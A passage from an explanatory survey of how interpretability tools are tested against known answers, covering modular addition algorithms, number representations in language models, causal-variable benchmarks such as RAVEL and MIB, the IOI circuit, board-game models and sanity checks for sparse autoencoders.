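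The interventions are the strongest evidence. They showed that the network depended on these frequencies and performed better without the others, whereas a periodic pattern in the weights alone might have been a by-product. However, the researchers could describe what went into and came out of the feed-forward part, but not how its neurons carry out the multiplication in step 2.

### How the answer changed

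*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Zhong and colleagues trained a range of similar networks in 2023 and found a second algorithm. They called the first one the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". The pizza appeared in networks whose attention was constant, meaning it could not vary with the input.

In the pizza algorithm, the network takes the average of the two points on the circle, which is the point halfway between them:

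½·(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2)·cos(w(a+b)/2)

The same holds for the sines. This midpoint lies in the direction of half the angle of the sum, so the feed-forward part has to double the angle. The final score is

score(c) = Σ over k of |cos(w(a−b)/2)|·cos(w(a+b−c))

The pizza algorithm's scores include a new factor, the distance from the centre of the circle to the midpoint of the two numbers, which is small when the numbers lie on nearly opposite sides. For example, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both give 2 modulo 7, so the clock algorithm gives them identical scores. The pizza algorithm at frequency 1 gives the correct answer a score of 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3. A researcher can therefore tell the two algorithms apart by checking whether the scores depend on the difference between the inputs.

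Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the doubling by running the feed-forward part on every input. Yip and colleagues worked out how it happens, in a network with p = 59. Each neuron has its own phase φ, which is a shift along the wave. The neuron computes

ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)]

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and adds the result to the score of each c with a weight proportional to cos(wc + 2φ). The phase of the output was almost exactly twice the phase of the input, and the phases were spread fairly evenly around the circle. The sum over many neurons of this kind approximates an integral:

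∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)]·cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3)·cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs once around the circle. This is the familiar way of estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and no neuron doubles an angle by itself. The pattern also held in another 150 networks. With this account, the researchers could put a limit on the layer's error from its weights, without running it on every pair of numbers.

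They also explained why the pizza networks' scores looked more like the clock's than they should have. These networks also use weaker waves at twice each main frequency, which compensate on inputs where the midpoint falls close to the centre.

All of these revisions concern how the network combines the two numbers. The encoding has stayed the same throughout, with numbers as points on circles at a few frequencies and a score that peaks at the correct sum. A tester can therefore still check whether a tool finds the frequencies. To test a tool's account of the algorithm, the tester must first find out which version the network has learned. Someone who assumed in early 2023 that all such networks use the clock algorithm would have marked a tool wrong for correctly reporting the pizza algorithm. This can't happen with a compiled model, because it is built from a program that specifies the algorithm.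 In modular addition, the known answer came from interpretability research, although the network is small enough for researchers to check that answer on every possible input.

### Tools tested on modular addition

Modular addition is still a standard testbed. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, used it to study how features change while the training loss stays almost flat. They calculated that if each neuron squares the sum of a wave in a and an equally strong wave in b, only two fifths of the variation in the result depends on a + b. The rest comes from waves in a − b, 2a and 2b. A tool that aims to reconstruct activations could therefore miss the wave in a + b entirely and still account for 60% of the variation. The waves in a − b, 2a and 2b may not be useful to the model. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the parts of the neurons' activations that depend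 on a + b at the five frequencies, the loss fell by 77%.

In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tried to find the features that matter for computation. Their method starts with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. It then measures how strongly each direction affects the next layer, drops the directions with no effect, and rotates the rest so that each feature should interact with as few features in the next layer as possible. Unlike an SAE, it assumes that a layer has no more features than activation dimensions.

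They tested it on five modular addition networks that differed only in their random starting point, and compared it with PCA alone. The results were mixed:

- In the middle layer, PCA produced about 14 features that were irrelevant to the output, across all five networks. The new method produced three.
- Among the ten most important features of each layer, the new method found 74 that followed almost a single frequency, against 68 for PCA. One network accounted for the whole advantage, and without it the count was 61 against 63.
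- The new method needed fewer connections across the attention part in all five networks, but across the feed-forward part in only three.

The method did better on small image classifiers, where it always needed fewer connections than PCA and found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles. When the researchers set this direction to the average value for the true category, one classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which supports their interpretation of it.

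On GPT-2 small, however, most of the method's features were no easier to interpret than those from PCA. The first four were exceptions and followed a token's position in the text, but PCA found very similar ones. The method sometimes let the researchers remove slightly more connections, but they could make little sense of those that remained. They concluded that the method in its current form doesn't work on language models, and suspected that the assumption about the number of features was the cause.

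If they are right, the modular addition test could not have revealed the problem. That network needs only a cosine and a sine for each of a few frequencies, and these fit easily in its residual stream of 128 numbers. The known answer was correct, but the small network lacked the crowding of features that probably caused the failure on language models. Even so, the mixed results were already a reason for caution.

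*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) used modular addition as a case where a method should fail. A crosscoder is like an SAE but reconstructs the activations of many layers from one set of latents. Several latents usually contribute to the same neuron, which makes their effects hard to separate. The researchers therefore added a training penalty that pushes each neuron's input towards a single latent at a time.

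On a small language model that writes children's stories, the largest latent's average share of a neuron's input rose from 30% to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and it could reach 92% with an increase of about 25%. In the modular addition network, reconstruction broke down once the share went past 60%. The researchers had expected a limit, because each neuron there needs both a cosine and a sine, which carry independent information.

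This is a useful test because the penalty could have given a neat but false picture. If it had reduced each neuron to a single latent without harming the reconstruction, the reconstruction error would have been a poor guide to whether the picture was true. The prediction also depends only on the encoding, so it holds whether a network uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. But the test does not show that neurons in the story model depend on one latent at a time. With a strong penalty, the reconstruction of that model's second layer preserved only about half as much performance as it did without one.

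### Numbers in language models

Periodic patterns also appear in language models, which learn about numbers from ordinary text. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, studied attention heads that turn an item into the next one in its sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". They trained SAEs on number tokens and similar words in Pythia-1.4B, and for each number found the latent that mattered most for producing the next one. Numbers with the same last digit often shared that latent. On average, the most common latent for a given last digit was shared by 58.5% of the numbers ending in that digit.

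Because the last digit is known, the researchers could also train a probe on it. The probe's directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with those from the SAEs. Without further training, the probe also gave the right position, modulo 10, for 94 of 102 items from other sequences, such as months and letters, so the model probably encodes the last digit in a general way. For 41.5% of numbers, another latent mattered more, and the reason is less clear. The SAE may have missed the feature, or the model may treat those numbers differently, and knowing the last digit isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

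Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, went on to ask how language models add. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them correctly. In GPT-J, the activations for numbers contained strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and also grew steadily with the size of the number. The researchers modelled the activation for a number a as

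h(a) = C·[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a matrix fitted to the data. A line combined with a circle gives a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and they call this version with four circles a generalised helix.

To find out whether the model uses this structure, they patched it in. They ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation of that number with a fitted version for the right one, and measured the increase in the logit of the right answer. At the best layer for each version, the average increases were:

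| What replaced the activation | Increase in the logit |
|---|---|
| The model's real activation for the right number | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine main directions from PCA | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix has nine terms as well, so its advantage doesn't come from having more terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect. But PCA did better than the helix on multiplication by 1.5, integer division and a simple equation, so the models probably encode numbers in other ways too.

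The researchers then traced how GPT-J adds two numbers, a and b. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. At some layers, the helix for a + b described the activation at the last token better than 27 directions from PCA. The researchers take this as evidence that all three models use the clock, although the helix for a + b had less effect in Llama3.1-8B. They could not isolate the step that combines the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b.

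Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different conclusion a few months earlier. They examined Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B on all four basic operations. In Llama3-8B, they used patching to find a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance. A probe could read the correct answer at the last position from about layer 16 onwards. In each of the later layers, about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, did most of the computation.

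Many of these neurons seemed to follow simple rules. One became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded, for example, to an even first number or to a number within some range. For "226 − 68 =", many such rules each slightly raise the score of 158. The researchers defined a set of rules, compared the prompts that most activated each neuron with the prompts that each rule covers, and matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. They call the whole mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

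Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other prompts. Each prompt relies on several rules, so accuracy didn't collapse. Switching off neurons from all the rules that apply to a prompt lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number from rules that don't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer from the applicable rules was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

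### Can both accounts of addition be right?

Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models can't explain the disagreement. The rules of arithmetic determine the correct sum, but the algorithm a model uses to compute it depends on the model's weights. Several algorithms give the right sum, and the same experiments can support more than one of them.

Take 26 + 68 = 94, and suppose that the model's final scores gave equal weight to the four periods of the helix:

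score(c) = Σ over T of cos(2π(94−c)/T)

The correct answer, 94, would score 4.00, while 84 would score 3.81 and 93 only 1.12. The same formula describes a set of simple rules. The wave with period 2 gives higher scores to even numbers, the wave with period 10 to numbers whose last digit is close to 4, and the wave with period 100 to numbers near 94. All four waves give 194 the same score as 94, so the model would need the line in the helix, or a rule about size, to separate them.

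Both descriptions could fit the same neurons, because the two papers examined different stages of the computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the input to each neuron before its nonlinear step and found smooth waves. Nikankin and colleagues looked at the activation after that step and at the answers it made more likely. For example, a neuron that receives a wave of period 2 can end up active only for even numbers.

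The interventions don't show which account is correct either. If a model encodes numbers as helices and gets the sum right, we should expect a helix for the sum at the last token, whether a clock or a collection of heuristics produced it. Under either account, switching off a neuron that responds to even numbers should mostly harm sums with even numbers.

The two accounts can therefore both be right about what the neurons respond to and how the model encodes numbers. Their stronger forms conflict, because one describes a single procedure for computing the sum and the other describes an unordered set of separate rules. But Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the clock may be one method among several, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves, though they call an earlier wave-based account "only a partial view".

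The pizza networks suggest how rules could add up to a procedure. Each neuron on its own looks much like a heuristic, since it becomes active for certain values of a + b and favours certain answers. Together the neurons form an algorithm, because their phases are evenly spread and each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase. A similar regularity in layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J would be evidence for the clock. If the neurons there covered the possible sums unevenly, and the model made its mistakes where coverage was thin, that would be evidence for the heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues found that the neurons they studied gave slightly less support to the correct answer on prompts the model got wrong, but a noisy clock could produce the same result.

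A tester can use arithmetic in language models to check whether a probe or a verbaliser recovers the two numbers, the last digit or the sum. MIB, a benchmark for interpretability methods, also includes an arithmetic task. But how GPT-J adds is not yet settled, so a tester cannot check a tool's finding that the model uses a clock or a bag of heuristics.

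## What do facts, names and board games with known answers test?

How models add is unsettled, but a tester who uses facts instead of sums doesn't need to know the model's algorithm. For example, the tester can look up the country, continent and main language of Paris in an atlas. If a model answers questions about all three correctly, the tester can check whether a tool locates each one separately in the model's activations.

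A city determines its country, continent and language, so a feature that only tracks "Paris" would predict all three. Researchers therefore edit a feature and check which of the model's answers change, rather than only reading the facts off the activations.

### Changing one attribute at a time

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset for this kind of test. It covers 3,552 cities with six attributes each (country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude), as well as Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The researchers use only questions that the model under study answers correctly.

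Suppose a tool has found a feature for a city's country. The test then works as follows.

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the feature's value at the end of the city's name.
2. Run the model on "Paris is in the country of" and replace the feature's value with the one from Tokyo. The answer should change from France to Japan.
3. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be French.

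This is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that can replace one feature instead of a whole activation. The outcomes tell a feature for the country apart from a feature for the city:

| Question about Paris | No edit | Swapping only the country | Swapping everything about the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | France | Japan | Japan |
| Language | French | French | Japanese |
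| Continent | Europe | Europe | Asia |

Huang and colleagues give each feature two scores. Cause is the share of edits after which the answer about the target attribute changes to the new city's. Iso is the share of edits after which the answers about other attributes stay the same. The overall score is their average:

Disentangle = ½ · (Cause + Iso)

A swap of the whole city that always worked would score 1 on Cause and about 0 on Iso. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0 on Cause and 1 on Iso. Both average about 50%, so a tool can reach that score without separating anything.

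### How distributed alignment search works

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a feature from examples of the edits that the feature should make possible. It starts with k random directions at right angles to each other. If these are the columns of a matrix U, the edit is

h_new = h_Paris + U·Uᵀ·(h_Tokyo − h_Paris)

where h_Paris and h_Tokyo are the activations for the two cities. The edit moves the Paris activation to Tokyo's position along the k directions and changes nothing at right angles to them. The model then continues from h_new. If the right answer after the edit is "Japan", training adjusts the directions to make "Japan" more probable, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

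For example, suppose activations have two numbers, (2, 1) for Paris and (0, 5) for Tokyo, and the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8). Along this direction Paris is at 2 and Tokyo is at 4, so the edit moves Paris to 4 by adding 2 · (0.6, 0.8), which gives (3.2, 2.6). This changes both numbers to edit one feature, so swapping either number alone could not have done it. This is why DAS looks for directions.

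DAS trains on the same kind of edit that the test uses, and someone has to supply the right answer for each edit. It can't find a feature that nobody has thought of. In these comparisons, it is mainly used to estimate how well a tool could do at a given point in the model.

Huang and colleagues compared several methods on Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, and reported each method's score at its best layer:

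| Method | Score on new cities and other entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS, also trained to keep other answers the same | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The SAE scores about the same as an edit that changed nothing would. Reconstruction error may be part of the problem, because every edit with an SAE passes the activation through the SAE's decoder.

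Even the best method could not do what the Paris and Tokyo example requires, because changing the country also tended to change the language. Latitude and longitude were just as hard to separate. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, so the model may not store these attributes separately. Continent and language were separable, so they are a fairer pair for testing a tool.

### City facts in GPT-2 small

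In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) used only country and continent. They found 40 cities with single-token names for which GPT-2 small gave both correctly. They then compared four public SAEs with DAS and with neurons (their term for the individual numbers in an activation). For the SAEs and the neurons, they trained a mask to choose which latents or neurons to swap.

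At layer 1, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Features | Changing the country: new country | Changing the country: same continent | Changing the continent: new continent | Changing the continent: same country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 99 |
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 48 | 97 |
| OpenAI SAE | 95 | 51 | 49 | 97 |
| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 37 | 52 |
| Apollo SAE, first version | 84 | 24 | 24 | 81 |
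| Apollo SAE, second version | 86 | 33 | 32 | 82 |

Neurons score 71% to 72% on average, and the best SAE scores 73%. To change the country, the mask swapped 89% of the neurons, replacing nearly everything about the city. To change the continent, it swapped only 12%, leaving nearly everything as it was. The correct continent answers probably include many pairs of cities on the same continent, for which any edit gives the right answer. The OpenAI SAE had almost the same pattern of scores, so both it and the neurons mostly failed to separate the two facts.

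The Bloom SAE had a more basic problem, because its reconstruction alone made the model lose about half of its knowledge of the cities, even when the researchers swapped nothing. With the OpenAI SAE's reconstruction, the model lost only 5%. Chanin and colleagues had avoided this kind of damage in the first-letter test by adding the reconstruction error back.

DAS scored about 95% through the first seven layers, so GPT-2 small has directions that separate country from continent, at least for these cities. Training and testing used the same 40 cities in different pairs. That makes the test easier than RAVEL's, where half the comparisons used cities or other entities that the methods had not seen in training.

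### Variables in multiple-choice questions and sums

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a wider set of tasks. The benchmark has one track for circuits and another for causal variables, which are the intermediate quantities in a proposed procedure for doing a task. The tasks are multiple-choice questions about colours, school science questions, two-digit addition, the name task described below, and the country, continent and language questions from RAVEL.

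Each original prompt comes with counterfactual inputs, which are altered prompts that supply the activation for the swap. How the prompt is altered determines which variable the test can isolate. For the multiple-choice questions, the proposed procedure first finds the position of the right answer in the list and then looks up its letter. Suppose the original options are A. gray, B. black, C. white and D. brown, and the answer is D. The altered question labels its options K, L, M and N, and the right answer is the second one, L. After the swap, the model should answer B, the second letter in the original list, if the swapped feature encodes the position, and L if it encodes the letter.

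The score is the percentage of edits after which the model gives the answer that the procedure predicts. These are some of the results, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Model and variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, answer position in colour questions | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Llama-3.1 8B, answer position in easy science questions | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
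| Gemma-2 2B, continent of a city | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Llama-3.1 8B, country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Llama-3.1 8B, carried digit in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

The benchmark has scores for both neurons and SAE latents on 16 combinations of model, task and variable. Averaged over layers, SAE latents scored lower than neurons on all 16, by 1 to 14 points. At the best layer, they scored higher on three, each by one point.

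The researchers chose latents and neurons with the same kind of trained mask, which made the comparison fair in one important respect. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope and were trained on general text, as they would also have to be for a researcher studying an unfamiliar behaviour. DAS usually beat the neurons, so there were useful directions that were not single neurons, and the SAEs had mostly not found them. These results count against using SAE latents to isolate a variable that someone has already named. They are weaker evidence on whether browsing latents can suggest a variable nobody had considered.

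The carried digit was hard for every method. In 17 + 25 = 42, the units add up to 12, so the school procedure carries a 1 to the tens. If a tester replaces that 1 with the 0 from 30 + 47, the model should answer 32. Results were no better than chance on Gemma-2 and only slightly encouraging on Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not represent a carried digit at all, or may do so in a way that no set of directions captures. Neither account of addition in the previous section requires a carried digit.

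*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition that used the same benchmark. One team entered the causal variable track with two methods that add non-linear steps to DAS. On Llama-3.1, the simpler method raised the average score from 75 to 84 for continent, from 58 to 70 for country and from 63 to 72 for language. On the carried digit, it scored 53, compared with 54 for ordinary DAS.

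A more flexible method can also score well by learning to compute a variable that the model itself doesn't have. Arad and colleagues cite work showing that non-linear methods can find potentially any variable this way, and they want further checks before anyone treats the gains as discoveries about the model. The flat result on the carried digit is mildly reassuring, since a method that could compute any variable itself might have found that one too. But the team's more flexible method has no score on that task.

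### Names in a sentence

GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). The repeated name, John, is the subject, and the other name, Mary, is the indirect object. A tester can change either name, or their order, and still know the right continuation.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) summarises the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for this task in 2022. Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads, pass on the repeated name and its position as a signal to ignore that name. Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Backup heads partly make up for the loss of other heads.

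Three attributes describe every prompt: the indirect object (IO), the subject (S) and which of the two comes first (Pos). Makelov and colleagues used them to build a supervised dictionary, with one vector for each value of each attribute:

activation ≈ average + u(IO) + u(S) + u(Pos)

The vector for "IO = Mary" is the average activation over prompts with Mary as the indirect object, minus the average over all prompts. To change the indirect object from Mary to John, they subtract one vector and add the other:

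edited activation = activation − u(IO = Mary) + u(IO = John)

The researchers then compare the model's next token with the one it gives when they patch in the activation from a prompt that has John in that role. They use this supervised edit as the standard for judging an SAE, where the edit removes one latent and adds another. They choose whichever pair of latents brings the activation closest to the target, so the SAE doesn't have to use the same directions as their dictionary. They also measure how much of the activation the edit removes, because an SAE with one latent for each complete combination of names could otherwise pass by replacing everything at once.

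SAEs of the original design reconstructed the activations well enough for the task but were clearly worse than the supervised dictionary at editing. Two newer designs, gated and top-k SAEs, came close to the supervised dictionary. They did better than SAEs did on city facts, but they were trained only on IOI prompts, and the top-k SAEs used exactly three active latents, one for each attribute. SAEs of the original design did even worse when trained on general text. On a second task, with a small model that writes children's stories, top-k SAEs trained on general stories also fell short of the supervised edit, even when the researchers changed eight latents. An SAE may therefore need training data that focuses on the behaviour being studied.

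The known attributes also exposed two faults. The first, feature occlusion, appeared in a name mover head whose input contains both names. Ablating either name's features changed the model's preference by a similar amount, so the model used both. At the best setting, SAEs had a latent with an F1 score of at least 0.5 for 85% of the indirect objects but only 10% of the subjects. The vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank them, the SAEs found more of the subjects. An SAE can therefore miss a feature that the model uses when another feature is only modestly stronger, and the reconstruction error would barely show the omission.

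In over-splitting, an SAE uses many latents for a property with only two values. Pos is either "indirect object first" or "subject first", but SAEs often divided it among ten or more latents, each active on a small group of prompts with no clear meaning. Similar latents appeared with different random starts and different training data, so chance alone doesn't explain them. In a toy model with two clusters of activations, an SAE with many latents could reach a lower training loss than an ideal SAE with two latents, even with unlimited data. As with absorption, the researchers first saw the problem in a trained model, then used a toy model to look for its cause.

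Latents that track a name perfectly may still have little effect on the model's answers. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, found latents in GPT-2 small that were strongly active for one indirect object and not for others. Ablating one lowered the logit of its name by about 0.7, but the model still answered 98% of prompts correctly with fifteen ablated at once. This is a small experiment by one researcher, with only 16 names.

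### Is the IOI circuit known well enough to grade a tool?

The spelling of the names and the correct continuation don't depend on any interpretability tool, but the list of attention heads does, because Wang and colleagues found it with patching.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) add two requirements for a circuit. It should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts matter on every example of a task, and specific, meaning that removing it harms performance on its own task more than on others. They tested circuits for six tasks, including IOI, in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using two automatic discovery methods.

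When the parts were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, the circuits were consistent across a task's examples. Under one method, the parts that occurred in at least half of the examples made up a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more under the other method. When the parts were individual feed-forward neurons, the circuits were specific to their tasks, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but only about 4% of each example's circuit recurred. The IOI circuit wasn't specific even at the neuron level, since removing it didn't lower accuracy on IOI.

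The circuits found depended more on the method than on the task. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical. One method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

These results show that a set of parts can pass the usual causal tests without being very specific to one task. They don't disprove the original circuit, which people worked out by hand in a model that Li and Subramani did not test. A tester can safely use IOI to check whether an edit to a name has the right effect, but the exact list of heads is better treated as a well-supported hypothesis than as an answer key.

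### Positions on a board

In a board game, the moves so far determine the position, so the correct state of every square is known after every move. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced this setting with Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves alone. In Othello, a player who encloses a line of the opponent's discs turns them to the player's own colour, so the colour on a square can depend on many earlier moves. Othello also has far too many possible games for a model to memorise.

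Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used Othello-GPT and a similar chess model to test more than 500 SAEs for each game. Chess gives 64 squares × 12 kinds of piece = 768 properties, such as "there is a white knight on f3". Othello gives 64 × 2 = 128. Their first measure, coverage, is the F1 score of the best latent for each property, averaged over all properties:

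coverage = mean over properties g of [ max over latents i and thresholds t of F1(i, t, g) ]

The second measure doesn't require one latent per property. The researchers used 1,000 games to find latents that are right at least 95% of the time when they indicate a piece on some square. In 1,000 other games, they rebuilt the board from whichever of these latents were active and calculated the F1 score of the result. The best scores were:

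| What the researchers tested | Chess coverage | Chess board | Othello coverage | Othello board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The untrained model received the same moves, so its low scores show that the SAEs detected something the trained models had learned. The gap between the two measures indicates that few latents reliably follow a single square, but many respond in some of the cases where a piece is there, and together they recover most of the board. The first-letter latents had a similar weakness, and probes did better there too.

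SAEs with 8,192 latents did better than SAEs with 4,096 on coverage and board reconstruction, which are measured against the known positions. The usual measures, sparsity and the effect of the reconstruction on the model's predictions, did not show this improvement.

It is less clear how far such results carry over to language models. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that an Othello model's activations need far more active dictionary features than a language model's, because so much of the board is relevant at once. A method that works well on one kind of model may therefore not work well on the other.

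The rules also determine which moves are illegal, and this lets a tester check a tool on events as well as positions. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, trained probes that could separate legal from illegal moves and identify which rule a move had broken. They also built a detector that needs no labels of illegal moves. It measures how far the activation travels from one move to the next,

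d_t = ‖z_t − z_(t−1)‖

and looks for an unusual change in this distance around move t. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranked the illegal one higher about 68% of the time. Applying it to the latents of a gated SAE raised this to about 75%. Here SAE latents did better than raw activations, unlike in the tests on causal variables, although this was the best of eight SAE designs and several of the others helped less or not at all.

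### When the tester's variables are not the model's

These tests use categories that people find natural, such as a country, a carried digit or a white knight. Makelov and colleagues object that earlier tests of this kind may have graded SAEs against concepts that the model doesn't use in its computation. They concede that they also chose their attributes in advance.

In the board games, a latent can score poorly even though it describes the model correctly. Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretable latents usually follow the player whose turn it is, as in "my king is pinned", instead of a colour. A latent that detects "my knight on f3" would therefore pass a test for white knights before White's moves and fail it before Black's. The researchers avoided this by using only activations from just before White's moves, which they could do only because they already knew how the model encodes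 the board.

Supervised methods can partly check whether a model has the distinction a tool failed to find. DAS could separate country from continent in GPT-2 small, so the SAEs can't have failed because the model lacked that distinction. Every method did badly on the carried digit, so a tester can learn almost nothing about a tool from a low score there. The check works best with methods that can only choose directions, because a sufficiently flexible method might supply the missing variable itself.

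Makelov and colleagues also tested their attributes before using them to grade SAEs. They replaced activations with reconstructions built from only the three attributes, and the model could still do the task. When they removed those reconstructions and kept the remainder, the model's preference for the right name fell as expected. Other sets of attributes worked no better. This is good evidence that the three attributes capture what matters for IOI, though getting it required a well-studied task with very regular sentences.

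A probe may read a variable almost perfectly even if that variable plays a smaller part in the model's predictions than the tester assumes. Cao and colleagues describe work by Vafa and colleagues on an Othello model trained on championship games. The model nearly always predicted legal moves, and the board was easy to decode from its activations. But when two openings led to the same position, the model could predict a move after one and reject it after the other. The position correctly described the state of the game, but the model's predictions also depended on how the game had reached it.

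## Could a tool score well without reading the model?

A tool can give the right answer without getting it from the model. For example, a verbaliser can recover the word " short" from an activation and then work out the spelling itself. If it receives an activation for "United States" and is asked about the currency, it could answer "dollar" from its own knowledge or by guessing a common currency.

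How much a right answer counts depends on how often a tool would be right anyway:

strength of evidence = P(right | the tool reads the model) / P(right | it doesn't)

In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found that a language model given only the text answered currency questions correctly 82% of the time. Even a tool that read activations and was always right would be only about 1.2 times (1/0.82) as likely to answer correctly as a tool that ignored them. If the tool that ignored them were right only 10% of the time, the ratio would be 10.

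A baseline estimates how well a tool could score without reading the model. If the answer could come from the prompt, the tester gives a language model the prompt and the question but no activations. If it could come from the tool's own training, the tester asks about something that only the model under study has learned. To rule out chance, the tester measures how well random guesses or random directions score with the same number of attempts.

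### SAEs on randomised models

Researchers often rate an SAE by how well a language model can describe its latents. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked whether such ratings are any lower when the underlying model has learned nothing. They trained SAEs on five versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

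- the trained model
- a version with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the model as it was before any training
- a control, in which every token received a new random vector each time it occurred

For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and had Llama-3.1-70B describe them. They then gave the same model texts with some tokens marked and had it predict, from the description, whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance.

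On Pythia-6.9B, the description scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The description scores differed more in the smallest models. The SAEs' reconstructions were about as accurate on randomised models as on trained ones.

The descriptions of the randomised models' latents weren't necessarily wrong. A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, so an SAE can find latents that respond to particular words, and a language model can describe them correctly. To see how far latents went beyond single words, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens:

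H = −Σ p(t)·log p(t)

where p(t) is the share of the latent's activation that falls on token t. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the randomised models it was usually lower and did not rise. High entropy isn't a sign of quality by itself, though, because the control had high entropy throughout.

The chess tests did separate trained models from untrained ones. One likely reason is that board games are very different from language, as Heap and colleagues caution. Another is that the chess tests compared latents with the positions of the pieces, whereas a description score can be high for any pattern a latent follows.

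### Random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, started with synthetic activations, where they knew every feature. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

x = Σ b_i·c_i·f_i

where f_i is a direction, b_i is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and c_i is its strength. About 20 features were present at a time. The SAEs had the correct settings, with 3,200 latents and 20 active on average. The researchers then measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation, and compared each true direction with the closest one in the SAE's dictionary.

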